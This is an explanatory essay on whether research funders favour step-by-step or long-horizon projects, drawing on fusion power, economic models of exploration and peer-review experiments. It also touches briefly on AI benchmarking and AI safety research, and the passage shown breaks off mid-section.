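# Funding for step-by-step versus long-horizon research: fusion power, the Lockheed Martin exception, and AI safety

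## The argument, its two opposite versions, and the terms it needs

Governments, foundations, investors and companies cannot fund all research, so they have to choose projects before anyone knows the results. People who depend on their money have long complained about these choices, often saying that funders favour projects that show results step by step and neglect those that produce results only at the end. The usual example is fusion power, which would generate electricity from the kind of reaction that heats the sun. The US government has paid for fusion research since 1951, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and no fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to a grid. The usual exception is a compact reactor programme at the US defence company Lockheed Martin. Some people make the same complaint about funding for research on the safety of artificial intelligence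 (AI).

The complaint contrasts two ways of building something. Piecemeal development proceeds in small steps, each of which gives a usable or measurable result. A transformative project gets almost all its value from one large final success. For example, even a remarkable fusion plant would be worth nothing to a power company if it produced only nine-tenths of the electricity it consumed.

### The early-results preference

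The argument has no well-known founding text. People mostly assert it in a sentence, while its premises turn up separately in writing about science policy. Put together, it runs:

1. Funders must justify their spending to a legislature, a board or investors.
2. Intermediate results justify it. An intermediate result is an outcome, seen before the end of a project, that tells a funder whether the project is likely to succeed.
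3. Transformative projects have few intermediate results.
4. So transformative projects get too little money, unless a patron who can wait pays for them.

Examples of the second premise are easy to find in practice. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism*, the eight questions that the US military's research agency uses to evaluate a project, ends with a question about the mid-term and final "exams" that will check for success. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), such a check can come before the first payment. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, recall a saying about proposals to work out the structure of proteins: "No crystal, no grant." Applicants needed the crystal to get funding, though producing it was often a large part of the work. NIH reviewers no longer score preliminary results separately, but many researchers suspect that these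 results still affect the overall score.

According to *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), applicants adapt by learning to stress feasibility and specify outcomes in advance, and the whole system drifts towards research that people can credibly promise. *On choosing meaningful research projects in the natural sciences* (2017) similarly describes agencies that, under pressure to deliver, welcome groups repeating an established process with a new twist. Both accounts are practitioners' impressions, which limits their weight as evidence.

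The conclusion that long-horizon projects get too little money also depends on an unstated premise, that a lack of intermediate results makes a project look worse than it is, so that moving money towards it would raise the expected value of everything the funder supports. Without that premise, the funder might be right to give less, because it has less reason for confidence and no obvious point at which to stop. Stephan and Franzoni suspect that peer review undervalues projects in this way. For illustration, a panel that weighs feasibility heavily will tend to pick a project worth 10 with a 90% chance of success over one worth 200 with a 10% chance, although the expected values are 9 and 20.

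EUROfusion, the European fusion research consortium, sees the state as the patron who can wait. It argues that public money does and should go mainly to long-term projects, and that whether a working reactor takes 20, 30 or 100 years is secondary. EUROfusion itself depends on public money. *How long is the fuse on fusion*, an older opinion piece in Physics Today, presents the state as less patient, describing long-term energy plans that compete with the oil and gas industry for attention while debt crises squeeze research budgets.

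### The long-horizon preference

The opposite argument also starts from the need to justify spending. A large enough promise can justify spending before there are any results, and nobody can check a thirty-year promise until the thirty years are up. Researchers doing modest work can promise only modest results, and their failures are visible at once. So grand, distant projects get the money, and work that makes modest, visible progress gets too little.

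US particle physicists make this complaint in *Snowmass '21 Community Engagement Frontier 6* (2022), a paper about lobbying Congress. They write that the US Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's physics, has focused on large-scale projects at the expense of basic research outside them. In the same passage, they warn against rejecting a young researcher's proposal because the ideas are too new or the contingency plans too thin. That sounds much more like the early-results complaint, but the two complaints are more compatible than they seem. A collider that costs billions comes with schedules and risk assessments that a funder can inspect during a long wait, while a theorist with an odd idea may have nothing to show.

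Intermediate results can also be used to support a grand promise. Gilinsky (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objects that the US government used the results of a laser experiment to promote civilian fusion. The experiment was meant mainly for weapons research, and he sees little promise in it for civilian fusion.

Telling the two preferences apart requires comparing projects of roughly equal expected value. Rejecting proposals that lack preliminary data would be evidence that funders prefer early results, as would cutting a project after a missed target that barely changed its odds of final success. Continuing to fund large projects through repeated missed targets, or choosing bold claims over modest ones with the same expected value, would be evidence that they prefer long-horizon research. Both preferences could exist at once, for instance if grant panels favored early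 results and legislatures favored long-horizon projects.

Total budgets do little to settle whether funders prefer step-by-step or long-horizon research. *A Public Path to Building a Star on Earth* (Michael Ford, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2024) puts the budget of DOE's fusion office at about $800 million and argues that success by mid-century will almost certainly take two or three times as much. But Ford also says that this budget is on a par with funding for research on the four main renewable technologies. Someone who believes funders prefer long-horizon research could cite that comparison as proof that fusion is very well funded.

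### Four properties that the argument runs together

Both versions treat ambitious projects as a single kind of thing, when at least four properties are in play. Risk of failure is the chance that a project misses its goal. Novelty is how far it departs from existing work. The horizon is the time between the first payment and the final result. Visibility of intermediate results is how much a funder can learn along the way, and here it is the lack of it that matters. A project can have any one of these almost alone:

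- **Risk.** Growing crystals of an awkward protein by standard methods may well fail. But the technique is old, the work takes months, and the chemist can see how each attempt is going.
- **Novelty.** Suppose a hospital tries an astronomer's proven image-sharpening software on its scans for the first time. The combination is new, yet the software already works, the trial takes weeks, and every scan shows how well it is doing.
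- **Long horizon.** A health survey that re-examines the same volunteers every two years for forty years uses familiar methods, runs little risk of producing nothing, and reports after every round.
- **Low visibility.** A six-month blinded trial of a generic pill against the original is short, routine and likely to succeed, and the sponsor learns nothing about the outcome until someone breaks the code.

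Stephan and Franzoni note that novelty, counted as combinations of references that no earlier paper has made, serves as a proxy for risk. The economic model in *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) shows why this proxy can mislead. In the model, a researcher chooses how novel a question to pursue and how hard to work on it. If the reward rises steeply enough with novelty, she works so much harder on novel questions that her output goes up. Otherwise, she fails more often as novelty increases. The link between novelty and risk therefore depends on what the funder pays for.

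The effect of a longer funding horizon is also hard to isolate. Scientists with long, secure funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US foundation, produce more hits and more flops than comparable NIH grantees, which suggests that they take more risks. But the institute also selects people differently and does not demand early results, and Stephan and Franzoni say that nobody can tell which of these differences is responsible. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) adds that a longer grant may simply let people work more slowly.

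Of the four, the early-results argument relies directly only on low visibility. Proof that reviewers mark down novel proposals supports the argument only to the extent that those proposals also lack intermediate results, which needs separate evidence.

### How money reaches research

Peer-reviewed grants are the usual way to fund university science. A researcher writes a proposal and other researchers judge it. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes two main models: independent reviews followed by a panel discussion, and standing panels with dedicated members. At NIH, panellists first score a share of the proposals alone. The panel then drops the worst, discusses the rest and scores them again, and the agency funds proposals roughly in order of rank until the money runs out. Writing one proposal takes about 25 to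 50 days, and between 10% and 25% succeed, so applicants spend a combined 100 to 500 days on proposals for each project funded. Preliminary data matter so much in this system because the main check comes before the project starts.

In a milestone contract, funder and recipient agree in advance on intermediate results, called milestones, and further money depends on reaching them. DOE has such contracts with eight fusion companies. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *The race to lead the world in fusion has begun*, a fusion company's plea for more federal money, describes the scheme as paying step by step, on the model of NASA's support for private spaceflight. Ford doubts the parallel because NASA's contractors were improving a technology that decades of public money had already proven, while fusion has no proven baseline. To set milestones, someone has to know enough about how to reach the final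 goal to choose the intermediate results.

Venture capital also comes in instalments, though less of the arrangement is written down. Investors buy shares in a young company in successive rounds, and the funding is staged because they can decline to continue before each round. Commonwealth Fusion Systems closed a round of $863 million in August 2025, bringing its total to nearly $3 billion, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Funding the fusion revolution*. A company between rounds can run out of money even if its science is still sound. *Towards a Framework for a New Research Ecosystem* (2023) discusses pooling such "long shots" with safer projects and government bonds, partly so that the leading project does not end for lack of interim funding, though this lowers the expected return.

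A company can also pay for research out of its own budget. No outside panel scores the proposal, and managers can wait as long as their superiors let them, or cancel without explaining themselves to anyone outside. A large company could therefore plausibly be the patient patron in the argument, but it won't necessarily work towards one distant success. Physics Today's *Lockheed Martin claims to be “restarting the atomic age”* (2014) quotes a press release in which Lockheed Martin promoted its reactor programme by citing its repeated cycles of design, building and testing, a description that fits step-by-step development.

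### Fusion power

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most plans for power plants use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. One nucleus of each fuses into a helium nucleus and a neutron, releasing 17.6 million electronvolts of energy, four-fifths of it carried by the neutron. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid*, a kilogram of this fuel holds about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules, compared with 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> for fossil fuel.

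Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse in useful numbers only in a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from their atoms. Even with perfect insulation, a deuterium-tritium plasma must reach about 50 million degrees to keep itself hot. The British engineer J. D. Lawson worked out in 1955 that the energy return depends on the fuel's temperature and on its density multiplied by how long it stays confined. A reactor can therefore hold a thin plasma for a long time or a dense one very briefly.

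Magnetic confinement is a long-horizon approach to fusion. Its most common device is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic coils and a current through the plasma keep the hot fuel off the walls. Tokamaks have been expensive mainly because they had to be large. In *Racing Towards Fusion and AI*, Heninger (2025) explains that a new superconducting tape allows magnetic fields twice as strong as those planned for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. He estimates that this cuts the necessary volume by a factor of eight and makes a first reactor cheap enough for venture capital to fund.

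In laser confinement, laser beams strike a tiny fuel capsule, or the inside of a metal case around it, which then heats the capsule with X-rays. The capsule's outer layer blasts off and drives the rest inwards, and the fuel burns in the billionths of a second before it flies apart. A power plant would have to repeat this in rapid succession.

The standard measure of success is the fusion gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) calls this the scientific gain and counts the input at the edge of the plasma or the laser target. An experiment breaks even in this sense at Q = 1. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that the National Ignition Facility, a US laser laboratory, was the first to pass that level, with Q = 1.5 in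 December 2022, and that it reached 4.13 in April 2025. The best tokamak result is still 0.64, from the Joint European Torus in Britain in 1997.

None of these figures counts the electricity that runs the lasers or the heating systems. For a plant what matters is the engineering gain, the electricity sent to the grid divided by the electricity fed back to run the machine:

$$Q_{\rm eng} = \eta_{\rm elec}\,\eta_E\,(Q_{\rm sci}+1) - 1$$

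Here $\eta_E$ is the share of the fed-back electricity that reaches the fuel as heat, and $\eta_{\rm elec}$ is the share of the total output that the plant turns into electricity. Suppose these are 50% and 40% for a tokamak. It then needs a scientific gain of 4 to power itself, and at a gain of 20 it sells about three units of electricity for each unit fed back. If a laser plant delivers only 10% to the fuel and also converts 40% of its output, it needs a gain of 24 to power itself and about 100 to sell three units for each unit fed back. Wurzel and Hsu likewise say that practical power will likely require a gain of at least 20 for magnetic confinement and at least 100 for lasers.

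Fusion is an awkward example of the third premise. It has a long horizon and has produced no usable electricity, but physicists have measured and plotted its intermediate results for decades. Those results give a funder only limited guidance. Wurzel and Hsu warn that energy gain is one of three equally important conditions for a commercial plant, alongside its economics and public acceptance. When they wrote in 2021, most private fusion companies had picked designs with weaker measured performance, hoping these would be cheaper to build or easier for the public to accept.

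### AI safety research

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying what happens inside them, and developing ways to train and control them. Some of this work produces measurable results on existing models within months, but some concerns systems that nobody has built yet and cannot be fully tested until they exist.

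## Why a funder might want early results: economic models and the case for small steps

Even a patient funder under no pressure to justify its spending might want early results, because they let it stop paying for a project that is going to fail. The funder can calculate how much this is worth with simple arithmetic.

### The value of being able to stop

Suppose a project costs 10 in its first stage and 90 in its second. It has a one in ten chance of success, and success pays 800. If the funder learns nothing until the end, it must spend the full 100 for an expected return of 80, so it loses 20 on average. Now suppose the first stage ends with a perfect test of whether the project will work. The funder always spends the first 10, but spends the other 90 only on a success. The expected value becomes

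$$-10 + 0.1 \times (800 - 90) = 61$$

A sensible funder should turn down the project without the test but accept it with the test, even though the odds, costs and payoff are the same in both cases. The chance of success must exceed 12.5% for the project to be worth starting without the test, but only about 1.4% with it.

Real tests make mistakes, and many payoffs come late:

| Test after the first stage | When the payoff comes | Expected value |
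|---|---|---|
| None | At once | −20 |
| Perfect | At once | 61 |
| Passes every success and 20% of failures | At once | 44.8 |
| Passes half the successes and 20% of failures | At once | 9.3 |
| Perfect | After 20 years, discounted at 5% a year | About 11 |

Rejecting good projects costs the funder more here than funding bad ones. When the test passes 20% of failures, the funder wastes 90 on each of 18% of projects, which costs 16.2 averaged over all projects. Rejecting half the successes affects only 5% of projects but costs a further 35.5, because each would have returned 710.

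Being bound to a bad enough milestone is worse than having none. If the payoff rises to 1,600, a funder that pays for both stages regardless of the test result expects to gain 60, while one that binds itself to the worst test in the table expects to gain only 49.3. A project that fails this test still has a 6.5% chance of success, which is worth about 104, more than the remaining cost of 90. The funder should therefore continue despite the failure, which staged funding allows but a strict milestone contract does not.

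The delay of 20 years cuts the value of the 800 to about 302 today. That lowers the expected value by 50, less than the 81 that the funder loses by having no test. But the two problems compound. If the payoff is 20 years away and the test passes 20% of failures, the project loses 5 on average, so slow projects need more accurate tests than quick ones. (Drug companies face a further penalty, since their patents run down while they wait for trial results.)

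A funder can prefer early results for these reasons without being biased against ambitious work. A critic who tests for such a bias by comparing projects of equal expected value has to include the value of being able to stop a project partway.

### How tests change what researchers attempt

The arithmetic leaves out that researchers choose their projects, partly based on what will happen to them if a project fails. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this choice with an employer and a worker, who could equally be an investor and an entrepreneur.

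The worker has two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period he can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance nobody knows. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, it is probably the better of the two. Suppose the conventional method works 70% of the time, and the new one has a 60% chance at first and a 95% chance after a success. A worker who tries the new method, and goes back to the old one if it fails, can expect 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.45 successes over the two periods. Sticking to the conventional method gives 1.4, so the new method is worth trying even though it looks worse at the start.

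The employer sees only the results. A bonus for every success would push the worker towards the conventional method, which is more likely to succeed in the first period. Manso proves that the cheapest contract that makes the worker explore pays nothing for an early success and rewards success in the second period. If the conventional method is tempting enough, the contract may also pay for an early failure. In the example, a worker who tries the new method is 1.33 times as likely to fail in the first period as one who uses the conventional method (40% against 30%), but only 1.16 times as likely to succeed twice (57% against 49%). An early failure is therefore better evidence of exploration than two successes. But paying for failure also tempts the worker to do nothing, so the contract has to add a reward for two successes in a row.

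Such promises have to be long-term, because an employer who can commit to only one period at a time has to pay more for exploration and sometimes cannot get it at all. The threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages shirking, but it also discourages trying new methods. If the temptation to stick with the conventional method is a bigger problem than the temptation to shirk, the employer should promise to keep the worker on, even in some cases where firing him after a failure would be cheaper.

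This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which all the gain came from stopping failed projects. Stopping after a bad result saves money on projects a funder already has, but the expectation of being stopped changes which projects people propose. A funder has to weigh these effects against each other, and the balance will depend on how easily researchers can switch to safer work.

In Manso's model, exploration depends on prompt feedback, because the worker has to know that the new method failed before he can abandon it. The harm comes from punishing failure, not from intermediate results themselves, but it can be hard to convince people that they won't be punished. Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches for experiments and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained that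 they were trying to win over the rest of the bank, which would not accept them if they failed too often.

The model is deliberately simple. Manso concedes that if the new method could produce a spectacular success in the first period, the best contract might reward that success. He expects this to matter little in practice, because such early successes are rare.

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, apply similar reasoning to academic science, where the scientific community hands out jobs and prestige. The community can see what scientists publish, but not how hard they worked or how much risk they took. A scientist with nothing to publish may have tried something bold or may have been lazy. If the community rewarded her anyway, scientists would have no reason to work hard. So it rewards publication, which penalises anyone whose bold project fails.

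In their numerical example, a project with risk *r* and effort *e*, each between 0 and 1, gives a publishable result with probability *e*(1 − *r*). Publishable results are worth *r* on average, so expected output is

$$s = e\,r\,(1-r)$$

Output reaches its maximum of 0.25 when scientists put in full effort and take a risk of one half. But scientists dislike effort and do not like to gamble with their livelihoods, and the reward system that suits them best produces only about 0.203, roughly a fifth less. Much larger rewards for major discoveries would bring output back to 0.25 but leave scientists worse off. Since scientists largely run their own system of prestige, they do not adopt such rewards.

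Gross and Bergstrom's proof that risk-taking falls covers only the case where effort affects the chance of publishing but not the value of what is published. In a second numerical example, where effort affects both, risk-taking also falls. They also assume that all scientists are alike and that each attempts a single project, whereas a real scientist can protect herself by running a safe project alongside a risky one.

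The distortion disappears if the community can observe effort, because it can then reward everyone who works, whatever the result. Gross and Bergstrom therefore exclude space exploration and high-energy physics from their model, since everyone in those fields can see that the huge teams are working. The same reward system could push a small laboratory towards safe questions without affecting a collider team, which is roughly the pattern that particle physicists complained about in the Snowmass paper. In the dispute between early-results and long-horizon preferences, both complaints could therefore be accurate without any funder having made a mistake.

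### Caution that nobody chose

In the models of Manso, Gross and Bergstrom, researchers look at the rewards and choose accordingly. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, instead simulated laboratories that never changed their habits, with the successful ones training most of the next generation.

Her simulation starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be cautious or risk-taking. A cautious laboratory succeeds 80% of the time and earns one unit of credit per success. Risk-taking laboratories earn more per success, from 2 to 20 units in different runs. But they always succeed less often than cautious ones, and between a quarter and half of them never succeed. In each of 1,000 rounds, the oldest laboratory in a random sample closes, and the one with the most credit in a second sample produces a new laboratory like itself.

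Risk-taking spread more than its average return would suggest. In one set of runs, risk-taking and cautious laboratories took over equally often when a risky success earned 10 units of credit. At that level, the average risk-taker could expect 0.5 units a round, against 0.8 for a cautious laboratory. Most risk-takers did badly, but the few best had more credit than anyone else, so their students got the jobs. Fiercer competition strengthened the effect because only the very top laboratories then placed students. O'Connor's result casts some doubt on the common view that competition makes science timid, though she warns that her model omits the pressure on young scientists to publish quickly.

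The outcome also depended on whether students could repeat their adviser's success. Someone who documents salamanders can train a student to do the same, but a student of Einstein probably will not match Einstein. When a risky success had a payoff of 7, risk-taking tended to spread if students inherited their adviser's success rate, and cautious science tended to take over if they drew a new rate at random. With a larger payoff, risk-taking can spread even without this inheritance, as in the runs with a payoff of 10.

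Some evidence supports O'Connor's assumption that risky work earns more credit when it succeeds. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), which covers biomedicine and chemistry, found that rare and risky strategies were more common in the most cited articles, and in the work of scientists who had won any of 137 prizes, than in other work. But studying winners reveals little about how often the same strategies failed.

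O'Connor offers her model only as an account of how caution could spread, and it contains no funder. A trend toward more cautious proposals would not by itself prove that grant panels are to blame.

### When a half-finished project has nothing to show

All this assumes that a useful test exists. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, gave a reason it might not for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. They were working on OpenCog, an attempt to build AGI from several interacting memory and learning components.

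Suppose, they wrote, that a mind needs ten parts working together. With all ten it matches a human, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it may hardly be able to do anything. Someone who inspected the project with six parts finished would see a failure, even though more than half the parts were in place.

They then added a stronger hypothesis, that for any particular task, a simple program written just for it will beat the six-part system. A part that has to work with other parts is harder to build than one that works alone, so the builders of the general system are always behind on any single test. One proposed test was for a machine to walk into an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee. Some researchers thought that only a system well on the way to human ability could do it, while others expected a specialised machine to manage it by tricks.

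Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers should not worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. They admitted they had proved nothing and said they would be delighted to have a good measure of progress to show to sceptics and funders.

This is the early-results argument in its purest form, and it also explains why the intermediate results are missing. But it does not show that funders should have paid. If six good parts perform as badly as six useless ones, a funder cannot tell a sound project from a hopeless one, and so faces the version of the example that loses 20. The funder would need much better odds or a much larger prize to justify going ahead.

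In the discussion that followed, Russell Wallace suggested combining many different tasks into one test. Goertzel objected that the ranking of systems would depend on how much weight each task received. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, now publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is close to what Wallace proposed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes how to place AI models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. The index uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test difficulty and test-takers' ability together. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index covers coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and "agentic" tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions.

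General models have improved steadily on this scale. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after. The method uses no information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it, so the rise is not built in by assumption.

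Progress was less steady from month to month. Between March 2023 and February 2024 the best score rose by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in the estimates. By December 2024 it had risen by another 16 points. A funder with a strict annual milestone could have cancelled the effort just before its fastest improvement.

The index counts each model's best score on a test across different settings, which somewhat overstates the models' ability. It also has no mark for human-level ability, so readers cannot use it to work out what share of the distance to that level remains. In a post about the index, Epoch AI calls the method an early attempt and notes that Google DeepMind, which makes some of the models on the scale, funded the work.

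Even so, the record counts against Goertzel and Wigmore's advice. Today's leading models do well on many kinds of test, and developers could measure their improvement long before the models matched people at everything. The ten-part argument may still hold for systems like OpenCog, since language models took a different route. But a funder in 2011 who refused to pay for general AI without intermediate results would still have joined the approach that eventually worked, only later.

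### The case for small steps

Another argument is that people should usually aim for something smaller in the first place. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made this case for government in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that officials cannot list every option, agree on how to rank their values, or predict the effects of sweeping change. They can, however, compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, try one, and correct it. Each step tests the predictions behind the previous one, and mistakes are easy to undo. Lindblom later added that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than occasional large ones.

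Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, replied in 1964 that small steps work only where existing policies are reasonably satisfactory and problems do not change much. Small steps can also fail to produce a new kind of technology, as improving candles would never have led to the electric light.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, applied the same reasoning to technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he pointed out that a technology is easy to change while it is young, but people do not yet know what problems it will cause. By the time they know, it is expensive to change. He therefore favoured technologies that stay easy to correct. In *The Management of Scale* (1992) he argued that large units, long construction times, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure make a technology inflexible. A company that needs ten years to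 build a plant, for example, may start several more before it discovers a fault in the first. Nuclear power was one of his main examples, and large tokamaks such as ITER have much the same features.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002). Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, the average overrun was 28%, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which Flyvbjerg wrote with Dan Gardner, reports average overruns of 120% for nuclear power plants and 1% for solar power. He attributes much of this difference to repetition. A solar farm consists of the same small panel installed thousands of times, so its builders soon get good at it. However, an overrun measures how wrong the forecast was,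 not whether the project was worth building, and a project that costs twice as much as planned can still be worthwhile.

Small units also seem to get cheaper faster. The usual measure is the learning rate, the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. In *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (2020), Charlie Wilson and colleagues compared energy technologies of very different sizes and found that smaller ones tended to have higher learning rates and to spread more quickly. Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan reached a similar conclusion about learning rates the same year. One likely reason is that small units give manufacturers more chances to learn, since a gigawatt of capacity takes one large reactor or 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels. But small technologies also tend to be simpler and easier to make in factories, so making a reactor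 smaller probably wouldn't be enough to give it the learning rate of solar panels.

Working in small steps also requires early versions of a technology to be useful. Solar cells powered satellites and pocket calculators long before they could compete on the grid, and those sales helped pay for improvements. A fusion plant that almost works has no such early market. This is the strongest reason for treating fusion as an exception, and it depends on how small a working plant can be, which is an engineering question.

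### Why giant projects get money anyway

Governments keep paying for enormous projects even though small steps are often better. Sometimes this is because the goal has no small version, but there are other reasons too.

Large projects are politically hard to cancel. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll examined six US government programmes to develop commercial technology, including the Space Shuttle and the Clinch River breeder reactor. They found that once a programme was big enough to spread contracts over many districts, legislators tended to keep it going after the case for it had weakened. International projects are similarly protected, because a country that pulls out loses its share of the contracts and annoys its partners.

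These coalitions do not always last. Many states supported the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, while they hoped to host it. Their enthusiasm faded after the Department of Energy chose Texas, and Congress cancelled the project in 1993, when it had already cost about $2 billion.

Past spending can also keep a project going. People are often reluctant to abandon something they have paid for, even when they can't recover the money. But continuing can be the right decision. Suppose a government approves a project that should cost 80 and be worth 100. After spending 70, it learns that the total will be 160. It should still finish, because the remaining 90 is less than 100, even though it would never have approved the project at 160.

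A low first estimate therefore helps anyone who wants a project to happen. Flyvbjerg attributes low estimates to both honest optimism and deliberate understatement by promoters competing for approval. Selection adds to the problem even if everyone is honest, because a funder that picks the proposals with the best ratio of promised benefits to estimated costs will tend to pick those with overestimated benefits or underestimated costs.

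This makes it harder to tell whether funders prefer long-horizon projects. A government that keeps paying through repeated delays may be attracted to a grand promise, or it may have believed a bad estimate years ago and now be continuing because the finished project is still worth the remaining cost. Clearer evidence of a preference would come from cases where funding continues even though the remaining cost plainly exceeds the value of the finished project.

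## How reviewers judge novel and risky proposals: experiments and observed panels

If funders prefer early results, that preference should show up in grant panels, which decide much of what university scientists work on. The preference is hard to detect in ordinary records, because a panel that rejects a novel proposal may dislike the novelty or may think the proposal is bad. Funders also usually keep individual reviewers' scores secret. Several teams have therefore run experiments on reviewers, and a Norwegian researcher spent three years observing panels.

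### The penalty for very novel ideas

In *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) built an experiment into a real competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on a hormone-related disease, offered $2,500 for each of the 12 best, and set aside $1 million for follow-up grants. It received 150 proposals, most of them a few pages long. The team recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school's faculty and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals, for a total of 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

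To measure novelty, the team hired a librarian to tag the proposals with terms from the standard index of medical research. A typical proposal had about 12 terms, which can form 66 pairs. Its novelty score was the share of those pairs that had never appeared in any of about 22 million published papers. Scores ranged from zero to 47%. This measure misses ideas so new that the index has no term for them. Like other counts of new combinations, it also does not measure risk.

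A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about 7 places out of 150. The reviewers also rated feasibility, and doubts about it explained less than half of the penalty. The early-results argument would suggest a larger share, because a lack of intermediate results mainly makes it harder to tell whether a project will work.

The working paper had described a fairly uniform penalty for novelty. The published version, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), reported that scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals and that the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth. Reviewers seem to have preferred moderately novel proposals.

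The published estimate also uses only 689 of the 2,130 pairings, covering at most 72 proposals. To separate novelty from quality, the team adjusted for each proposal's topic, length and features, and for the applicant's publication record, but they had all this information only for applicants from the school itself. After these adjustments, the most novel proposal's estimated score was about 2.7 points below the least novel's on the ten-point scale. Without them, novelty and scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.03), so the finding depends on the adjustments being right. Boudreau and colleagues point out, though, that adding further controls did not weaken the estimate.

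The team assigned reviewers at random but could not do the same with novelty, so their evidence about reviewers is stronger than their evidence about novelty. Reviewers scored proposals close to their own research about a point lower than proposals far from it. When the team ranked proposals by only the closest specialists' scores instead of everyone's, the average proposal moved by 32 places. So the choice of reviewers can matter much more than an ordinary difference in novelty.

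Boudreau and colleagues think that experts misread very novel ideas by applying rules learned on familiar ones, but they concede that such ideas may really have worse prospects on average. They also found no sign that reviewers disagreed more about novel proposals, though one might expect more disagreement if those proposals were more likely to end in either major success or failure.

### When a proposal has a stated risk

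Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, tested how reviewers react to risk rather than novelty. They recruited 605 experienced reviewers, nearly all of whom had recently served on NIH panels. Each reviewer read two invented summaries of 300 to 400 words, like those a lead reviewer might read to a panel. One described an outstanding proposal with no weaknesses, and the other described research that was also important and innovative but had a risky approach, an inexperienced lead scientist, or both.

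Most reviewers gave the riskier proposal a worse overall score than the outstanding one. The share was 65% when the risk came only from the scientist, 79% when it came from the approach, and 88% when it came from both. The risks also weakened the link between a proposal's overall score and its scores for significance and innovation. Gallo and Schmaling conclude that risks dominate reviewers' judgements and can outweigh the reward for a promising idea.

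The experiment is good evidence that reviewers notice and penalise risk, but weak evidence that they are too cautious. Reviewers should mark a proposal down for added risk if its potential benefit stays the same, because its expected value is lower. Testing whether they mark it down too much would require varying the benefit as well, to see how much extra benefit makes up for a given risk, but the summaries varied only the risks. They also described the risks more concretely than the benefits, which Gallo and Schmaling acknowledge may have influenced the scores.

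One stated risk was that serious side effects in the first part of the project would make the remaining parts impossible. A funder paying in stages could stop at that point, as in the two-stage example above. The reviewers could only score the whole project, so they could not recommend paying for the first part and then deciding whether to fund the rest.

Reviewers also disagreed more about the riskier proposals. The scoring scale may explain some of this, since scores for outstanding proposals cluster at the top. Gallo and Schmaling used a personality test as a proxy for risk tolerance, but it did not predict the overall scores. Fewer than one in ten of the people they contacted completed the survey, although those who did resembled NIH reviewers in years since their degree, sex and similar characteristics.

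### What reviewers do with each other's scores

Panel reviewers usually learn what their colleagues think before they settle on a final score. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) studied how this affects their scores, using two real competitions run by an American medical school. The first offered prizes of up to $1,000 for short proposals on using computation to solve health problems. The second offered five grants of up to $50,000 for research on microbes in the human body. Together they involved 369 reviewers, 97 proposals and 761 reviews.

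Each reviewer scored a proposal alone, saw a range of scores that supposedly came from other experts, and could then revise the original score. The researchers had invented the other scores, so what a reviewer saw did not depend on anyone else's opinion of the proposal. Reviewers in a small control group saw only their own scores again, and none of them changed their scores.

Criticism moved reviewers more than praise did, but the size of the difference depended on which reviews the researchers compared:

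| Reviews compared | Change after seeing lower scores | Change after seeing higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| Only reviews with a middling original score | −0.63 | +0.56 |
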